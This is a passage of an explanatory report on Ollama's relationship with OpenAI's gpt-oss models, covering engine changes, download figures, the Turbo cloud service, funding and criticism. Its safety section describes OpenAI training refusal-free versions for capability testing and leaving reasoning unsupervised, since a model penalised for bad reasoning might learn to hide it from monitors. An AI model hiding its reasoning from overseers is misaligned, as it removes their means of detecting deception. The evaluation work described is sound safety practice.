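Ollama kept using its own engine after this. When Google released its Gemma 4 models in April 2026, Ollama again wrote its own implementation on top of ggml, covering text, images and audio. This time its developers took more care over compatibility, and one of their changes made the names of the audio weights match llama.cpp's. They also ran 55 tests comparing their prompt format with the published template and found eight bugs.

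Ollama (2026) records that it reversed an update to its copy of llama.cpp in February. The entry gives no reason, but a failed update would fit the trouble hodgehog11 had described.

In June 2026, with version 0.30, Ollama switched to running GGUF models through llama.cpp itself, and it credited Gerganov's team. Files made for llama.cpp now run on that engine, so Ollama no longer needs to write a second implementation of each new GGUF model. The llama.cpp project has used its README to ask for feedback on how to package the engine better for programs that depend on it.

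The switch brought back the risk that an upgrade would break a working model. In *Nemotron3 super 120Gb on ollama v0.30.x-v0.31.2 is broken*, a user of NVIDIA's developer forum reported that a large Nemotron model had worked in version 0.24.0 but stopped mid-answer after the change. Going back to the old version fixed the problem in all 20 tests. The user traced the problem to the code that interprets the model's output, so llama.cpp's arithmetic was probably not at fault.

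Ollama has kept its separate engine for Apple computers, built on Apple's MLX framework. The notes for version 0.32.3, reproduced in FreeBSD's *misc/ollama*, list updates to "the MLX and llama.cpp engines". Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) shows that Ollama was still fixing model-loading and GPU memory problems in version 0.40.17, released on 21 November 2026.

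## What the collaboration did for OpenAI and for Ollama

OpenAI wanted developers to use its models on hardware it did not control, and Ollama already reached those developers. Ollama got a famous model to offer on the day it launched its first paid service.

### Why OpenAI returned to open weights

OpenAI announced its plan for an open model in March 2025, more than four months before the release. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, gave commercial reasons in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). Start-ups and developers had told the company that they wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, adjust their speed, or run them on their own premises with full control of their data. An open-weight model gave OpenAI something to offer businesses that can't send their data to its hosted models.

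OpenAI was also under pressure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded earlier in 2025 that the company could be "on the wrong side of history" on open source. When gpt-oss came out, the developer-tools company Tessl recalled the remark, pointed to competition from Meta and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and suggested that OpenAI was trying to win back researchers and developers. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* treated Chinese competition as the main motive.

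The timing fits that reading. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models in *The ATOM Report* and found that total downloads of Chinese models overtook those of American models in late July 2025, days before the release. OpenAI wrote that capable open-weight models made in the US would help expand "democratic AI rails". Altman's explanation, quoted in Fortune (2025), was that the company wanted to get AI to as many people as possible.

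OpenAI did not rank these motives, and they are compatible. It kept gpt-oss separate from its main business. At launch, it did not offer the models through its API, the paid interface for developers, and said only that it might consider doing so later. It also directed customers who needed image input or built-in tools to its paid models. Other companies therefore had to do most of the work of distributing gpt-oss.

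### Ollama as a route to home users

In its gpt-oss repository, OpenAI directs people with consumer hardware to Ollama. OpenAI had little of its own to offer them, because its reference code was largely educational and it had not tested that code on Windows. Ollama gave them a simpler way to run the models and took on helping users when something broke, though it did not always do this well.

OpenAI would have reached home users without Ollama, since LM Studio and llama.cpp also ran the models from the first day. Microsoft also brought a GPU-optimised gpt-oss-20b to Windows through Foundry Local, its program for running models on a PC, and through an add-on for the VS Code editor. Ollama mainly contributed its existing following. Even *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama*, a hostile essay from Sleeping Robots, calls Ollama the most popular way to run language models locally.

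Download counts suggest that Ollama handled a minority of gpt-oss distribution. On 9 May 2026, Ollama listed 6 million downloads for the two models together. On 23 May, Lambert and Brand recorded 68.3 million downloads of gpt-oss-20b and 37.8 million of gpt-oss-120b on Hugging Face, almost 18 times as many in total. The two counts are not strictly comparable. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated tests and from servers that fetch the same files repeatedly, while a person who runs a model at home may download it once and use it for a year.

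On Hugging Face, each gpt-oss model was the most downloaded in its size class. gpt-oss-120b had six times as many downloads as the runner-up, Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct, and gpt-oss-20b had almost twice as many as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Lambert and Brand also compared each model with the tenth most downloaded model in its class at the same age. gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many downloads a week after release and 20 times as many after 180 days, so people did not lose interest once the launch publicity ended.

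Other figures also support this. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* reports that at the end of 2025 OpenAI's two models had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models or all of Mistral's. *State of AI* (2026) found that gpt-oss quickly came to serve a significant portion of the requests for open models on OpenRouter. Ollama contributed little to either result, because the downloads were from Hugging Face, a separate source of the files, and OpenRouter's traffic goes to hosted models.

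If OpenAI hoped to restore the American lead, though, its two gpt-oss models were not enough. Between August 2025 and March 2026, the Chinese lead in total downloads grew from 23 million to 428 million. By March, OpenAI had 79 million downloads, while Alibaba's Qwen family, which has dozens of models in many sizes, had 942 million.

### Safety after the weights are public

OpenAI can filter requests, suspend accounts or withdraw a faulty model on its own service, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Whoever runs those weights decides which safeguards to apply. Such security concerns led OpenAI to postpone the release indefinitely in July 2025, according to heise online.

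Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested what a capable attacker might achieve with it. It trained versions that no longer refused biology and cybersecurity requests, and had testers inside and outside the company measure what these versions could do. OpenAI concluded that they did not reach the "high" level in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for judging dangerous capabilities. Three independent expert groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI adopted many of their recommendations. It also offered $500,000 in prizes to outsiders who found new safety problems after the release.

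This is decent evidence about two serious risks, within the limits of what the training methods of August 2025 could reveal. It is little evidence about more ordinary misuse, such as writing fraudulent emails, which requires no unusual ability from a model. Altman accepted that there would be some harm. He wrote in a launch statement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, that the company expected "far more good than bad" to come of the model.

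Ollama probably added little to the most serious risks. The weights were on Hugging Face anyway, and a person with the skill and hardware to retrain a 117-billion-parameter model doesn't need Ollama to run it. Ollama made more difference to people with no technical background, who could now talk to the model without a company filtering the conversation.

The release let people running gpt-oss through Ollama read the model's raw reasoning. Ollama advertised this as an aid to debugging and trust, although OpenAI advised against showing the reasoning to users. OpenAI was concerned that it might contain invented or harmful content, or information that the developer had told the model to leave out of its answer.

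OpenAI had left the reasoning unsupervised in training because it thought a model penalised for bad reasoning might learn to hide it, which would make the reasoning useless for detecting deception or misuse. As a result, the reasoning follows rules less well than the answers do. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer tells gpt-oss-120b not to say "5" in any form and to use a decimal between 4 and 5 instead. When asked to count to 5, the model repeatedly writes "5" in its reasoning and then answers "1, 2, 3, 4, … and then about 4.9".

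Ollama's advice and OpenAI's are compatible for debugging. Someone building an application needs to see why a tool call went wrong, and OpenAI published the reasoning partly so that developers could monitor it. But because the reasoning may contain errors, it can help a careful reader find a mistake without making the answer more reliable. A reader who takes it for a verified explanation will trust the answer too much. Ollama's users are often both developers and end users, so OpenAI's advice doesn't fit them neatly. Ollama's announcement included no warning beside the feature, though one would have been enough.

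OpenAI later released a tool for those who had to provide their own safeguards. On 29 October 2025 Ollama announced a partnership with OpenAI and ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) on gpt-oss-safeguard, according to RSS Parrot's *Blog · Ollama*, a copy of the company's news feed. These reasoning models are for safety classification, or judging whether content breaks a set of rules, and come in the same two sizes as gpt-oss. The two companies thus kept working together after August, regardless of what had happened with the GGUF files in between.

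### Turbo and the cloud models

Ollama had given its software away since 2023. On the day gpt-oss was released, it launched Turbo, a $20-a-month service that ran models on data-centre hardware through the usual Ollama app and commands. At first Turbo offered only gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Ollama said that all the hardware was in the United States and that it did not log or retain queries. Subscribers had hourly and daily limits, and Ollama promised usage-based pricing later.

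The larger gpt-oss model suited Turbo well because it was free to download but needed an 80 GB GPU, so the launch created demand from many people whose own machines couldn't run it. Sceptics objected that the same $20 a month would buy a subscription to OpenAI's own, stronger models. The better argument for Turbo was that developers could try the model before spending thousands of dollars on hardware, then move the same application to a local machine.

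Ollama soon relied less on OpenAI's models. A September 2025 copy of Ollama's *Turbo* already lists a third model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1. On 19 September the company introduced cloud models, which users run with ordinary Ollama commands after signing in. The example in Ollama's *Cloud models* (2025) shows the two gpt-oss models beside DeepSeek-V3.1 and a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model for programming. In October Ollama added GLM-4.6 and MiniMax M2, both Chinese models.

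gpt-oss gave Ollama an occasion to start charging, but it probably wasn't the reason. A company can't arrange data-centre capacity, payments and accounts in an afternoon, and an investor-funded business with a free product needed income in any case. OpenAI's contribution was a well-known model of the right size and a date on which many people would be looking.

### Money and users in 2026

On 9 July 2026 Ollama announced a $65 million funding round led by Theory Ventures, which brought its total funding to $88 million. The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers* reports that by then Ollama billed for cloud use by GPU time rather than by token. Ollama said it reached 8.9 million developers a month and would spend some of the money on more cloud capacity.

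Ollama's work connecting its software to popular coding tools and agents is a likelier cause of the 2026 growth than the gpt-oss release, although Ollama hasn't published figures that would settle it. Open Source For You's *Ollama Secures $65M Series B For Local AI Developer Tools* (2026) reports that the number of developers has doubled since January 2026, so about half of them arrived at least five months after the release. On 15 January, Ollama announced that OpenAI's Codex, a command-line program that reads and edits code, could use open models through Ollama, with the two gpt-oss models as its first examples. It did the same for Anthropic's Claude Code a day later, and for the personal assistant OpenClaw in February.

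Much of Ollama's other work began before the gpt-oss release in August 2025. Ollama had made its software compatible with OpenAI's programming interface in February 2024, announced its own engine in May 2025 and released its desktop app on 30 July. It had also used the phrase "partners with" for Meta's Llama 3.2 in September 2024 and IBM's Granite 3.0 a month later. The direct results of gpt-oss were limited to the MXFP4 kernels, support for harmony, the first two Turbo models and a working relationship with OpenAI that led to gpt-oss-safeguard. The association may also have helped Ollama with investors. By July 2026 Ollama claimed partnerships with every major model laboratory and hardware maker, and OpenAI's name makes that claim more convincing.

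### The case against Ollama, and for it

The Sleeping Robots essay, a one-sided piece by a former user, gives the fullest version of the criticism. Its oldest complaint is that Ollama did not properly credit llama.cpp. According to the essay, Ollama's README did not mention llama.cpp for more than a year, and the packaged program lacked the copyright notice that llama.cpp's licence requires. A user asked Ollama to correct this in early 2024 and had no response from the maintainers for over 400 days. Ollama eventually added one line at the bottom of the README naming llama.cpp and Gerganov.

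The essay also objects to the names Ollama gives models. In January 2025 Ollama used the plain name "DeepSeek-R1" for small Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained further on R1's output, so people thought they were running the full 671-billion-parameter model and blamed DeepSeek for the results. Another complaint is that the desktop app appeared in July 2025 without a licence or public source code, beside a link to the open-source project. Ollama published the code in November.

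Finally, the essay treats the move to cloud hosting as a betrayal of users who chose Ollama for privacy. Some cloud models run on other companies' servers, and according to the essay, Ollama's promise not to store prompts doesn't cover those companies. This is the most serious current complaint, because a user who picks a model from a list may not realise that it runs remotely. The complaint doesn't apply to gpt-oss run locally, which needs no outside server.

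Critics complained that Ollama was letting OpenAI benefit from the goodwill Ollama had earned among supporters of open software. The complaint has some merit, because OpenAI put "oss" in the name of models whose training data it kept private, and launching them alongside trusted community projects made the name easier to accept. But OpenAI did release the weights under an Apache licence, and it was no more secretive about data than its competitors. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

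Ollama's defenders first point to the work it saves. Someone who uses llama.cpp directly may have to compile it for their graphics card, install another program to switch between models, and write configuration files so that it starts with the computer. People who do this for a living may find it easy, but many of Ollama's users would have given up. Even the essay acknowledges that making llama.cpp accessible was "a real contribution, briefly".

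They also point out that free software still needs paid maintainers. A subscription for optional hosting is one of the milder ways to pay them, since the local program remains free and anyone can copy its server code. That is a good defence of Turbo, but not of the missing copyright notice, which would have cost nothing to include. Most of these disputes began before gpt-oss or would have happened without it. The release added the quarrel over ggml and gave the cloud business its first customers.

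### gpt-oss in late 2026

When gpt-oss came out, Artificial Analysis called the larger model the most intelligent that could run on a single H100 GPU and the smaller one the most intelligent for a consumer GPU (quoted in Willison, 2025). Sixteen months later, the best open-weight models are far ahead of both. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models on 3 December 2026, about three months behind the best public closed model, and Amazon's Ergo first among American ones, about six months behind. Raschka's comparison does not mention gpt-oss.

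The smaller gpt-oss model also has new competition on home computers. Observatoire IA Formation lists two 30-billion-parameter models recently added to Ollama. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, like gpt-oss, uses only a few billion parameters per token, and Meta's Muse Glimmer accepts images as well as text.

Yet people still use gpt-oss heavily. In mid-2026 Tunguz, in *Open Source*, put its volume on OpenRouter at 36% of that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and attributed this to buyers who care more about cost or speed than the highest accuracy. Tunguz has invested in Ollama and so benefits if open models succeed, but the explanation is plausible for a model that needs so little computation per token. The licence also helps. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, notes that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require a separate agreement from large companies that sell access to them,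 while gpt-oss does not.

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, is one of the models OpenAI used to measure the performance of Jalapeño, its custom chip for running AI models. OpenAI published the first results in August 2026 in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. A public model is convenient for this because other chipmakers can run the same weights.

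OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, which runs from 2023 to August 2026, gpt-oss is OpenAI's only entry and the only American one after Llama 3.1 in July 2024. OpenAI's list of releases from 9 July to 4 November 2026 includes several GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models but no open-weight ones. In *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*, a thread on the company's forum, a user was still asking in 2026 for another gpt-oss model, with 48 billion parameters, which would put it between the first two in size.
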